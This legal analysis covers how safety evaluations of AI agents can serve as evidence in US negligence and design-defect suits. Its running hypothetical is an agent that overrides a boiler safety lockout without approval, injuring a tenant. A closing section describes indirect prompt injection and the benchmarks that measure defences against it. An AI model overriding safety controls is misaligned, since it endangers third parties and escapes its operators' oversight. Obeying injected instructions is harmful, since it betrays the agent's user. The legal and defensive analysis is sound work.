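# Safety evaluations as evidence of the standard of care for AI agent developers

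## The legal questions and the records that may answer them

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as browsers, code and online accounts, with little human supervision. Their developers run safety evaluations mainly to find and fix problems. These are structured tests of whether a system behaves harmfully or can be made to. In the United States, a person injured by an agent can sue its developer under tort law, the largely judge-made law of compensation for wrongful injury, and the test results may then be used as evidence. Much of such a suit depends on the standard of care, meaning the care that a reasonable developer would have taken in the circumstances. What the developer measured before release and how it responded to the results are directly relevant to whether it took that care.

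A hypothetical accident illustrates the rules. A property company in California (the deployer) uses an agent to handle tenants' repair requests. A different company (the developer) built the agent and sells access to it. One January night, a tenant writes that the heating is off. The agent finds that the boiler has shut down on a safety lockout, overrides the lockout through the building's control software, and closes the ticket. Because the flue is blocked, carbon monoxide leaks into the apartment upstairs, and the woman who lives there suffers lasting brain damage.

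Four months earlier, the developer's testers had run the agent on 50 simulated maintenance jobs, and it had overridden a safety lock in four of them. They had also tried a version that stopped and asked a human before touching any safety control. That second version overrode no locks but left more jobs unfinished, and the developer released the first.

The injured woman has two main claims against the developer, negligence and design defect. On the negligence claim, the jury decides whether the company took reasonable care in building, testing and releasing the agent. The design-defect claim is about the agent itself, and the jury decides whether its design made it unreasonably dangerous.

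### Negligence

A plaintiff suing a developer for negligence must establish that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that she was harmed, and that the breach caused the harm. In California, the judge decides whether the duty exists and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it, according to the notes to the state's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024).

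Duty is rarely the obstacle when someone gets hurt physically, because everyone owes a general duty of care and courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of public policy. Lost money is another matter. In a 2019 case about a gas leak, California's Supreme Court held that the defendant had no tort duty to guard against purely economic losses. That limit matters a good deal for agents, since so much of their work involves accounts and purchases. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a sales agent that malfunctions, through its developer's carelessness, and defrauds a customer. Under existing negligence doctrine neither the developer nor anyone else is liable to that customer. (This is why the invented agent poisons someone instead of emptying her bank account.)

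Breach means falling short of the standard of care, and courts mostly leave that standard as vague as it sounds. The best-known attempt at precision comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. She sank with her cargo of flour. Had her owner been careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

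B < P × L

Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbor, during daylight working hours, the owner should have had someone aboard.

As a hypothetical, the boiler agent handles 300,000 faults a year, one fault in 600,000 ends in a poisoning, and each poisoning costs $5 million. The expected loss is half a poisoning, or $2.5 million, a year. If asking a human first would prevent nearly all of that loss and cost building managers $600,000 a year in time, reasonable care required it. If it would also leave jobs unfinished, costing customers another $4 million a year, the burden exceeds the expected loss and the developer was entitled to leave it out. The four overrides in 50 simulated jobs are evidence about P but don't establish it, because P also depends on how often real boilers lock out for a dangerous reason, which no simulation of the agent measures.

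Under California's instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers use Hand's variables to organize the argument, but jurors don't have to do the arithmetic.

A plaintiff who claims that the developer tested too little must prove that this breach caused the injury. That means showing that more testing would have exposed the flaw, and that the developer would then have fixed the agent or held it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that the opacity of AI models makes this so hard to show that developers should face strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of breach is strong. Causation is less of a problem in the boiler case because the testers had already found the flaw and tried a fix.

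The plaintiff has to prove each element by a "preponderance of the evidence". *Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction from the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont, defines this as proof that something is "more likely than not". If the evidence balances exactly, the side with the burden loses.

### Design defect and its two tests

Strict liability for products took hold in the United States in the 1960s. Judges reasoned that someone injured by a mass-produced product could hardly be expected to find out what had gone wrong in the factory, so they dropped the need to prove carelessness. The plaintiff instead has to show that the defendant sold a defective product and that the defect injured her. A manufacturing defect, such as a hairline crack in a bottle, affects one unit, while a design defect is present in every unit. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks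 Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, notes that lawyers usually classify harmful outputs from AI agents as design defects, because they stem from training and not from a faulty sensor or component.

American courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the older, consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a use or misuse that the maker could foresee. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (2010), which is guidance for judges, repeats the classic example of a bicycle whose brakes do not hold. In California, the judge first decides whether ordinary users can form minimum safety expectations about the product. Perhaps they can expect that a maintenance agent should not switch off safety devices, but this is a guess.

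The consumer expectations test leaves so little room for a testing record that a plaintiff in California could win on it without the jury seeing a benchmark score. Under the rulings collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), what scientists knew about a danger is irrelevant to what consumers expected. The rulings also generally bar experts from testifying about consumers' expectations, and they stop the manufacturer from defending itself with an expert analysis of risks and benefits.

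The record is central under the risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the danger that the design creates against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. The California instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, lists the gravity of the potential harm, its likelihood, the feasibility of a safer design at the time of manufacture, and that design's cost and disadvantages. These are roughly Hand's variables, and one California appeals court has said that in design cases there is "no practical difference" between negligence and strict liability. But under strict liability, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, a California defendant has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The developer's own trial of the ask-first version provides evidence on almost every item on the list, and a plaintiff could also use it to help prove a reasonable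 alternative design.

States differ widely in how they test for design defects. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, counted seven states that keep the classic consumer-expectations test and sixteen jurisdictions, including Texas and Michigan, that require both risk-utility analysis and proof of a reasonable alternative design. The others combine the two tests, and five of them let the plaintiff win on either. California courts apply the risk-utility test when the facts are too complex for jurors to judge without experts. In Illinois, once either side introduces evidence of an alternative design, the jury hears only the risk-utility instruction.

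Nevada's highest court refused to require plaintiffs to offer an alternative design, partly because the defendant may be "in complete control of the necessary information" (opinion extracted in CALI's teaching materials, *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*). That concern applies to an AI lab at least as much as to a carmaker. But the choice of test may matter less in practice than in theory. Clune cites a survey of consumer-test states which found that plaintiffs nearly always offered an alternative design even though they didn't have to.

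### Is an agent a product?

All of this assumes that an AI agent is a product, which the law had not settled as of mid-2026. Courts have traditionally treated products as tangible things and services as human skill applied for a client, and software fits neither category well. In 2023 a California trial court held that social media platforms were not products, but in 2025 a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as one.

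The first major ruling on a chatbot favored the plaintiff, a Florida mother who sued over her son's death. The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* argued that their chatbot app was a service, but the federal court treated it as a product because the alleged harms arose from alleged defects in its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). OpenAI has since argued the opposite in lawsuits over ChatGPT, calling it a "software based service", according to the National Law Review.

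For agents there are respectable arguments both ways. The case for a service is strongest when the maker runs the system itself and supplies outputs for a fee, as Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concedes, though he expects courts to end up calling agents products. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, would ask how widely the maker has distributed the thing. A chatbot that everyone gets in the same form looks like a product to her; an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's files looks more like a service. (The European Union has largely avoided the argument by revising its product liability directive to cover software, AI systems included.)

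If a court decides that the boiler agent is a service, the injured woman loses her strict-liability claim but keeps her negligence claim, as happened in the California social media case. Even if every agent is a product, product law applies only to those that someone has sold or distributed. Negligence also covers harm caused by an agent that its developer is still using internally.

The way models are trained is another reason to think testing evidence fits more naturally in a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan points out that training finds a model's internal settings by automated trial and error, so nobody designs them in the usual sense. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little, asking jurors about "an alternative design" addresses it only indirectly. Sharkey answers that a plaintiff can cite testing choices in a product claim too, and she quotes a court that made adequate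 testing part of a manufacturer's duty. Both points seem right, and plaintiffs can bring both kinds of claim. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, has separate counts for defective design in strict liability and in negligence. These are allegations that OpenAI can contest.

### What testing leaves behind

A lab that tests an agent before release produces several kinds of record, and outsiders can see only some of them.

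| Record | What it contains | Who can normally see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark scores | Results on a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule | Headline scores are often public; individual outputs, repeat runs and private benchmarks are internal |
| Red-team transcripts | Step-by-step logs of people or programs searching for harmful behavior | Internal, apart from chosen excerpts; outside testers may hold copies |
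| System card | The developer's account of a model's test results and safeguards, issued with the model | Public |
| Risk report | The developer's case for how dangerous the model is overall and why its safeguards suffice | Sometimes public, often with parts removed |
| Launch-review notes | Memos, messages and minutes from the decision to release | Internal |
| Mitigation tests | Comparisons of the system with and without a safeguard, including lost usefulness | Mostly internal, with occasional summaries in system cards |

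In the boiler case, the developer might have written in the system card that the agent "occasionally" bypassed safety controls in simulation. The transcripts would show what the agent did in each of the four jobs, and the mitigation test would show that having it ask for approval first stopped the overrides, and what drawbacks that had. To learn why the developer released the version it did, a lawyer would need the launch-review notes. Somebody may have written there that customers would find the approval step annoying or, much more helpfully for the developer, that the building software had its own protection against overrides.

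The deployer also has records, such as the permissions it gave the agent and the log of the incident. Someone will have to match these with the developer's tests, because developers update their systems often and the deployed version may not be the one tested. Records from after release matter too. Sharkey stresses that manufacturers have duties after sale, so a developer cannot red-team a model once and then ignore what users report.

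### From complaint to verdict

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out her allegations. At this point she usually has only the public record, so she quotes the system card and the published scores and infers the rest.

The developer will probably move to dismiss, arguing that the law gives the plaintiff no claim even if everything in the complaint is true. At this stage the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and does not weigh test results, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has not shown that anything was defective. The product ruling in *Garcia* came at this stage.

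In discovery, which comes next, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The injured woman's lawyers see the 50 simulated jobs for the first time, though the sides may dispute whether trade secrets or privilege protect them. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

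Few jurors could understand a red-team log without help, so both sides hire experts. The judge decides whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that decision. If the judge excludes the only witness who can explain the simulation, its transcripts may have very little value as evidence.

At trial, the jury weighs the remaining evidence under the instructions described above. It often returns a general verdict, which combines breach, causation and the other issues into a single answer, so even a verdict may not show how much weight the jury gave a particular test result.

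*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that the rest can take years. The parties in *Garcia* and four related cases agreed to settle in January 2026, and by mid-2026 few suits over chatbots or agents had gone beyond the early stages. There is therefore very little case law on what a language model's benchmark score or red-team transcript proves, so lawyers on both sides have to argue from cases about older products such as cars and drugs.

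## What a testing record can be used to prove

Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) surveys 107 reported cases about such older products, from forklifts and ladders to bicycle helmets, in which the court substantively discussed an industry standard. It uses "standard" broadly, to cover government regulations, engineering bodies' specifications, a company's internal policies and the ordinary habits of a trade, so most of what a lab writes down about testing would count. The survey found that complying with a standard almost never wins a case by itself, and that violating one rarely loses it. Much depends on what the lawyer wants the standard to prove, because a judge may let jurors use a document for one purpose but not for another.

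Hurwitz and Lu compiled their survey by searching a legal database for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and reading the results, so they missed unreported rulings. They warn that the sample is too small for serious statistics. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey chapters from case summaries and an outline. Hurwitz and Lu's checks included asking the chatbot whether it was making anything up, and at least one footnote still combines the names of two cases into a third. The general pattern is believable because it matches decades-old leading cases, but the summaries of individual rulings are less trustworthy.

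### What the developer knew

In the boiler case, the plaintiff would first use the transcripts of the 50 simulated jobs to prove that the developer knew about the danger. A developer is negligent only if it could have foreseen the danger, and this developer's own testers had seen it occur in the simulations.

Courts have often used a company's internal studies to show what it knew about a risk. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite decisions that relied on oil companies' documents about contamination, a breast-implant maker's study of its own product, and Ford's cost-benefit analyses of the Pinto's fuel system. They expect courts to use AI safety logs in the same way. A developer can't avoid liability simply by declining to test, because under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a seller is presumed to know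 whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

The test doesn't have to match the accident exactly. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) explains that the exact way an injury happens doesn't matter if the developer should have foreseen harm of that general kind. Carbon monoxide poisoning is an obvious risk when a machine overrides a boiler's safety lockout, even though nobody in the simulation was poisoned. A lab's public warnings may also count against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many frontier companies openly acknowledge that serious misuse is possible, which makes such misuse hard to call unforeseeable. They add that foreseeability is a pliable concept, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

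A testing record may fail to prove what a developer knew at release because of its date. In a Mississippi case that Hurwitz and Lu describe, the court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not, by itself, prove what the industry had known in 1974. A red-team report finished a month after release has the same weakness, and a report on last year's model may prove little about this year's. Even a well-timed result proves only that the developer knew about a failure. Developers of any complex product know about failures they haven't fixed, so the jury still has to decide whether releasing the product anyway was reasonable.

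Mukherjee and Chang would go further, arguing that a developer can't plead ignorance of a risk described in its model's training data. This seems too broad. Large models train on much of the public internet, which describes nearly every way a boiler, a ladder or a medicine can hurt someone, so almost every harm would count as foreseeable. Their argument about logs is stronger, because a developer whose logs show that its system flagged a particular action as risky has a specific warning.

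### What other developers do

They compare the developer who ignores such warnings with the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the forecasts of an approaching storm. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, and the owners argued that there was no custom of doing so. Judge Learned Hand ruled against them. He wrote that reasonable care is usually what people in a trade commonly do, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

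Custom can help a plaintiff too. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant sued his landlord over injuries from a shattered glass shower door, when shatterproof glass was already in wide use. New York's highest court held that jurors could treat this custom as powerful evidence of what reasonable care required. The custom did not bind them, so they still had to decide whether the landlord had behaved reasonably.

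Suppose three of the boiler developer's four main rivals make their agents ask before changing a safety control. The jury may infer that the precaution was well known and affordable, and that the developer fell short of the standard of care by leaving it out. Courts generally treat departures from an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If none of the rivals takes the precaution, the developer will argue that it was as careful as anyone, and the plaintiff will cite *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a company can be negligent even when it follows industry custom.

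It is doubtful that the practices of four or five labs amount to a custom. Hurwitz and Lu reason that custom deserves weight because it reflects collective experience, and an industry this young has little. A shared practice might come from years of trial and error or from one lab recently copying another. Choi was more hopeful in 2024, arguing that commercial developers could plausibly agree on methods because they are few and build their models in similar ways. But he also noted that software engineers have long failed to agree on what "reasonable" development involves, and that little evidence shows any one approach to be safer.

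Developers of coding agents show some signs of following a common practice. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both require a user's approval before certain technical steps, such as running commands. For Yao, the open legal question is whether the same controls also stop an agent before it spends a large sum or endangers a third party. A plaintiff would have trouble extending a custom about software commands to physical equipment such as boilers.

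A plaintiff may not need to prove an industry custom. In The T.J. Hooper, tug owners were divided over radios, and Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the defendants. The developer depends more on showing that an industry view exists, and it will have to explain who formed that view. In a Wisconsin case about a voluntary standard, the evidence raised doubts about whether the committee behind the standard was broadly representative. A lab that cites best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies support, should expect the same objection.

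### The developer's own policy

When outside norms are limited, a company's written procedures may be the most concrete standard a court sees. Hurwitz and Lu expect this to happen often with AI.

If the boiler developer's launch policy forbids the release of any agent that has overridden a safety control in testing, and a manager waived the rule to meet a deadline, the plaintiff would offer the policy, the test results and the waiver together. Jurors could infer that the developer itself considered the precaution necessary and practical. Courts in the survey treat internal standards as relevant to due care but not decisive, and a company's departure from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when the departure increases the risk. If the policy cites a government framework, the developer will struggle to argue later that the framework is irrelevant to its work.

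The inference is weaker if the policy required more than reasonable care, because a company can break a very cautious rule of its own and still have been as careful as the law requires.

Plaintiffs sometimes try to get around this by arguing that a company that adopts a policy takes on a legal duty to follow it. That usually requires proof that someone relied on the undertaking, or that it increased the risk. The woman upstairs had never heard of the launch policy, so she could not have relied on it. In litigation over Syngenta's corn, a federal court rejected this kind of argument from plaintiffs who had suffered only financial losses and pointed to the company's alleged commitment to an industry policy.

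### What the developer told its customers

Suppose the system card did say that overrides happen "occasionally", when the transcripts show them in 8 percent of jobs. A lawyer could cite both to argue that the developer had misled its customers.

According to Yao, a claim for negligent misrepresentation requires that the defendant supplied false information in the course of business for someone else's guidance, without reasonable care, and that the other person justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Test records can prove that the information was false and that the defendant did not take reasonable care. They can also show that the defendant did no testing to support a statement. In *Herrera v. Sherrill*, a Maryland federal case in the Hurwitz and Lu survey, the court allowed expert opinions that the defendant had advertised compliance with a technical standard without testing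 for it.

The injured woman would struggle to show reliance because she never read the system card, so this claim fits the property company much better. Its managers might have kept the agent away from boilers had they known the real figure. The company could also use this claim to seek purely financial losses, which ordinary negligence law often doesn't let it recover. But "occasionally" may not be false, since one reader might consider eight percent of simulated jobs occasional while another finds it alarming. Vague words like this give customers less information than a number would and are harder to prove wrong.

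The system card is more useful to the woman upstairs as evidence in her negligence claim, because it shows that the developer knew about the overrides and chose a mild word for them.

### Punitive damages

Jurors award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant. The plaintiff generally has to show something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of it, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

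A testing record can show that the developer knew of a danger, and a mitigation test can show that it had a remedy. The launch-review notes then become the most important document in the case, because they may show why the developer didn't use that remedy. A remark that it would annoy customers suggests that the company traded safety for convenience, while a remark that the building software had its own protection suggests an honest mistake. The testing also counts in the developer's favor, since a company that looks for a danger, tries a fix and records its reasons is not obviously indifferent to the people it may hurt.

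Compliance with standards seems to help defendants more against punitive claims than elsewhere. Hurwitz and Lu cite a federal case in Georgia in which the judge ended a punitive claim before trial because the forklift met both federal workplace rules and a voluntary industry standard. The protection isn't complete, and other courts have treated a company's failure to adopt private safety guidance it knew about as a sign that it was more to blame.

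### Good scores in strict-liability cases

In a negligence case, evidence that a company met a recognized standard is relevant to whether it took reasonable care. In a strict-liability case, the jury is supposed to judge the product, not the company's conduct, and courts disagree about whether jurors should hear such evidence.

Under Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. The jury can consider compliance, but compliance doesn't rule out a defect. The section covers only statutes and regulations, so it doesn't directly help a lab that followed voluntary guidance. But many courts admit evidence about voluntary standards in design-defect cases, as one factor among several.

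Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023). It held that a manufacturer may not use compliance with regulations or industry standards to show that its design passes the risk-utility test. The court reasoned that such evidence "does not prove any characteristic of the product" and diverts jurors to how the manufacturer behaved and what a standards organization would think, neither of which is relevant to weighing a design's risks against its usefulness.

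California takes a middle position. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), its Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as the feasibility and cost of another design. The boiler developer could use its rivals' practice to argue that an ask-first agent would have been expensive, but not to argue that it should win because it had been as careful as everyone else.

Suppose that a developer's agent scored 98 percent on a public safety benchmark, and that the industry regards 95 as a pass. Under the Pennsylvania rule, the developer probably could not tell a strict-liability jury that its agent had passed. The score itself might be admissible, because a count of how often the agent overrode simulated locks seems to describe a characteristic of the product, as a load test does for a ladder. A careful lawyer would therefore offer the raw results and leave out the pass mark,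 though it is uncertain whether a Pennsylvania judge would accept that distinction. The rule should also prevent a plaintiff from arguing that an agent was defective merely because it scored below 95.

The rule also affects which claims a plaintiff brings. A passing score is still relevant to negligence, so a plaintiff in Pennsylvania suing a lab with excellent scores may do better to drop the negligence claim to keep the scores from the jury.

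### Standards written for AI

Hurwitz and Lu sort the standards now emerging for AI into four families:

- Management standards describe how an organization should identify risks, run tests, document decisions and respond to incidents.
- Performance and testing standards include benchmarks and other methods of measuring a system.
- Operational standards concern precautions in use, such as monitoring, age limits and human approval.
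- Labeling and marketing standards limit what a company may claim about its system.

Safety evaluations are mostly a form of testing, and testing standards are among the least settled. Much of the material consists of system cards and red-team reports that each lab designs for itself. Judges tend to trust a standard that looks like tested engineering practice and distrust one that looks like advocacy, so a lab's own benchmark may not persuade them.

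Standards for managing AI are more developed than standards for testing agents. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and companies can be certified as meeting them. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts and regulators had adopted few such standards by spring 2026. Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 is a protocol for testing agents.

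Choi complained in 2024 that NIST's framework lists broad values such as fairness and resilience but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment", and that NIST admits experts disagree about how to measure risk. He thought the standards required by a Biden executive order might be more useful, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan still gives NIST a role in developing national standards for particular fields, such as healthcare and energy.

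If no standard covers the agent in dispute, experts will probably use standards from related fields such as software safety and cybersecurity. Courts have sometimes allowed experts to rely on "equivalent" standards and left the jury to decide how well they apply.

Hurwitz and Lu end their survey with seven questions for predicting how a court will treat a standard. The table applies them to a hypothetical ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by the boiler developer.

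| Question | The developer's certificate |
| --- | --- |
| Which theory of liability is at issue? | Relevant to negligence; a Pennsylvania court would probably exclude it from a strict-liability claim |
| What is it supposed to prove? | That the company had an orderly process for managing risk, which is some distance from proving that this agent was safe |
| Where does the standard come from? | Recognized international bodies; one federal court cited ISO's development process as a reason to trust its standards |
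| Does it apply to this defendant and this risk? | It fits an AI developer, but it has no specific rule about boilers or safety locks |
| Does the timing fit? | The standard is from 2023; the developer must also have held the certificate when it released the agent |
| Can an expert use it reliably? | Only by connecting the management system to the decision to release this agent |
| Does it have any force beyond evidence? | None by itself, unless a statute gives it some |

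In cases about agents, the hardest question may be whether a standard applies to the defendant and the risk at issue. Courts have excluded workplace-safety rules from suits against manufacturers because those rules bind employers, and one Ohio court excluded a hammer standard because jurors might have thought it legally bound the person swinging the hammer. An agent that controls a building's boiler has a developer, a deployer, and perhaps another company that connected it to the building's controls. Each will have reason to argue that the relevant standard was written for one of the others.

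### Proposals for a standard of care

None of these documents specifies how much testing is enough or what a developer must do about a bad result. Several scholars have proposed answers, and their proposals would lead to different outcomes in the boiler case.

Ramakrishnan would keep ordinary negligence as the foundation, largely because it lets courts count benefits that the developer doesn't capture. His example is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever a user misused an answer to harm themselves, the developer would make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. The same reasoning would let the boiler developer point to tenants whose heating came back sooner because the agent didn't wait for a human.

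He would also make breach easier to prove. When a model clearly malfunctions, or does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the plaintiff could take her case to the jury with no further evidence of carelessness. Plaintiffs in such cases could probably find the evidence eventually, he concedes, but the cost of looking for it lowers the settlements they can get and may deter some from suing. Overriding a boiler's safety lockout would probably qualify as a malfunction. The testing record would then change hands, so to speak. The injured woman could reach the jury without it, while the developer would need it to show that it had been careful. (He mentions a more aggressive version in which the developer would bear the burden of proving this.)

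Ramakrishnan also proposes a wider duty of care. Developers would have to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, even when the only harm is financial or emotional. This duty would also cover the sales agent that defrauds a customer.

Choi wants courts to examine the people who build AI systems, because he thinks focusing on the technology lets engineers distance themselves from the harm it does. Under his account of reasonable care, a modeler must know the techniques in common use but needn't adopt cutting-edge research. The expected skill depends on the job, so a court would hold a model designer to a higher level of training than someone who cleans data.

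Choi then suggests that customary care, the standard courts apply to doctors and lawyers, may fit better while the field is so unsettled. Under that standard, courts judge practitioners by what others in their profession actually do, and where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough. This would largely reverse *The T.J. Hooper* for AI labs. If a respectable group of developers releases maintenance agents after 50 simulated jobs and tolerates a few overrides, the boiler developer has a good defense, whatever a jury might think of the practice. Only obviously unacceptable conduct would remain easy to condemn, and Choi would like someone to compile a list of the worst practices, as others have done in cybersecurity.

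A serious objection to giving labs this much deference is that AI engineering has no equivalent of the medical licensing boards that can discipline a bad doctor. Choi doubts that licensing is essential to professional status. Hurwitz and Lu found no strong parallel to medical deference in the cases they examined, and they suspect that the lack of a self-regulating profession will make courts less willing to presume that AI companies' practices are reasonable. Their view seems more likely to prevail, at least while the customs are only a few years old and were written by the companies that profit from them.

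Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" is the most specific proposal, and it concerns the agent's design. A developer would meet it by building in four things:

1. The agent asks for confirmation before any high-risk action, meaning one that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences.
2. It displays its uncertainty and its sources when someone may rely on its advice.
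3. It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident logs of what the agent did and who approved it.

Missing logs would count against whoever controlled the logging. Yao argues that courts could apply all this without much machine learning expertise, because they would only have to check whether the features exist.

The boiler agent fails the confirmation requirement because it overrode the lockout without approval, endangering the people upstairs. Hand's formula made the need for confirmation depend on its burden. Yao asks for proportionate checks during long tasks but requires confirmation before a high-risk action, so the developer's figures on unfinished jobs would matter much less.

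Yao's four requirements do not include testing before release, which is a weakness if the aim is to define reasonable care. A confirmation step can be ineffective, and Yao acknowledges that the standard is untested and that users may become habituated to the prompts. A building manager who receives 40 approval requests a day may well approve them all without reading them, and the developer would have to run an evaluation to find out whether this happens.

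## Showing that a safer design was feasible

If the woman upstairs argues that the boiler agent should have asked a human first, she is proposing a reasonable alternative design. In many states she can't win a design-defect claim without one. She has to name a specific alternative and show that it was available when the developer sold the agent. She must then show that it reduces the risk, that it would have prevented her injury, and that its cost and any loss of usefulness were acceptable. Published safety evaluations can help with every step, but they are much better evidence of reduced risk than of what caused a particular accident.

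### Three versions of the rule

Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson, who drafted this rule for the American Law Institute, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they put Hand's negligence formula into plain words but kept the word "negligence" out of the rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability.

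The jury considers whether a safer, cost-effective version of the same kind of product was possible, not whether the whole category does more harm than good. A plaintiff therefore can't simply argue that nobody should sell agents that control boilers. Most courts also judge the design by what the seller could have known at the time of sale.

The official comments make the plaintiff's job somewhat easier. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, she doesn't need to build a prototype, and the alternative design needn't have been on the market if an expert testifies that the maker could reasonably have adopted it in time. But the design must be practical, and the jury has to consider its overall safety, including in situations unlike her accident.

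Twerski and Henderson, who were assessing their own work, claimed that in the overwhelming majority of states, a plaintiff must offer plausible proof of an alternative design to get a design claim to the jury. Fifteen years later, Clune found more variety among the states. Some combine this requirement with the risk-utility test, and she counted five others that instruct jurors on consumer expectations but still make the plaintiff prove an alternative design.

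Critics have attacked the requirement since before the Institute adopted it. Bradley's *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2014) quotes one who wrote that the requirement "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law". According to Clune, Nebraska's Supreme Court had the more practical objection that the rule forces the plaintiff to answer a defense before the defendant has presented it, since whether anyone could have made the product safer is normally part of the defense.

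California puts the burden on the defendant. The rule comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). In August 1970 Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. His coworkers shouted at him to jump, and as he scrambled away a piece of lumber hit him. His witnesses proposed several safer designs, and the defense had an answer to each:

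- Outriggers, which are stabilizing arms, would have turned the loader into a crane.
- Seat belts would have stopped the operator from escaping in an emergency.
- An automatic lock on the leveling lever was unnecessary because the manual lock was adequate.
- No transmission made for such vehicles had a "park" position.

A developer defending an agent will probably make similar arguments. The jury in *Barker* found for the defendants, but the court reversed the judgment because the jury instructions had demanded too much of the plaintiff. The court also held that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, because the feasibility and cost of alternatives are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer".

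Section 82.005 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires a plaintiff to prove that there was a "safer alternative design", one that would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk "without substantially impairing the product's utility". The design must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control, using "existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge". The chapter covers negligence claims over defective products too, so a plaintiff can't avoid the requirement by calling a bad design negligent, at least if the agent counts as a product.

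New Jersey's rule is closer to a defense. According to New Jersey Courts, a manufacturer wins outright by proving that no practical and feasible alternative existed. If one did exist, the jury must still decide whether it was reasonable and whether leaving it out made the product unsafe.

### Candidate designs for an agent

Much of the published evidence on safer agent designs concerns indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it obeys them as if they came from its user. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for these attacks, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. It measures how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its tasks, which roughly correspond to the two sides of the risk-utility test.

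A plaintiff could propose training the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The usual evidence is a comparison of two models. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) compared Meta-SecAlign models, which have this training, with the Llama models they are built on and found them measurably more secure. Outsiders can see that a new version of a closed commercial model scores better than the old one, but they usually can't tell which change in training was responsible, so it is hard to name a specific alternative.

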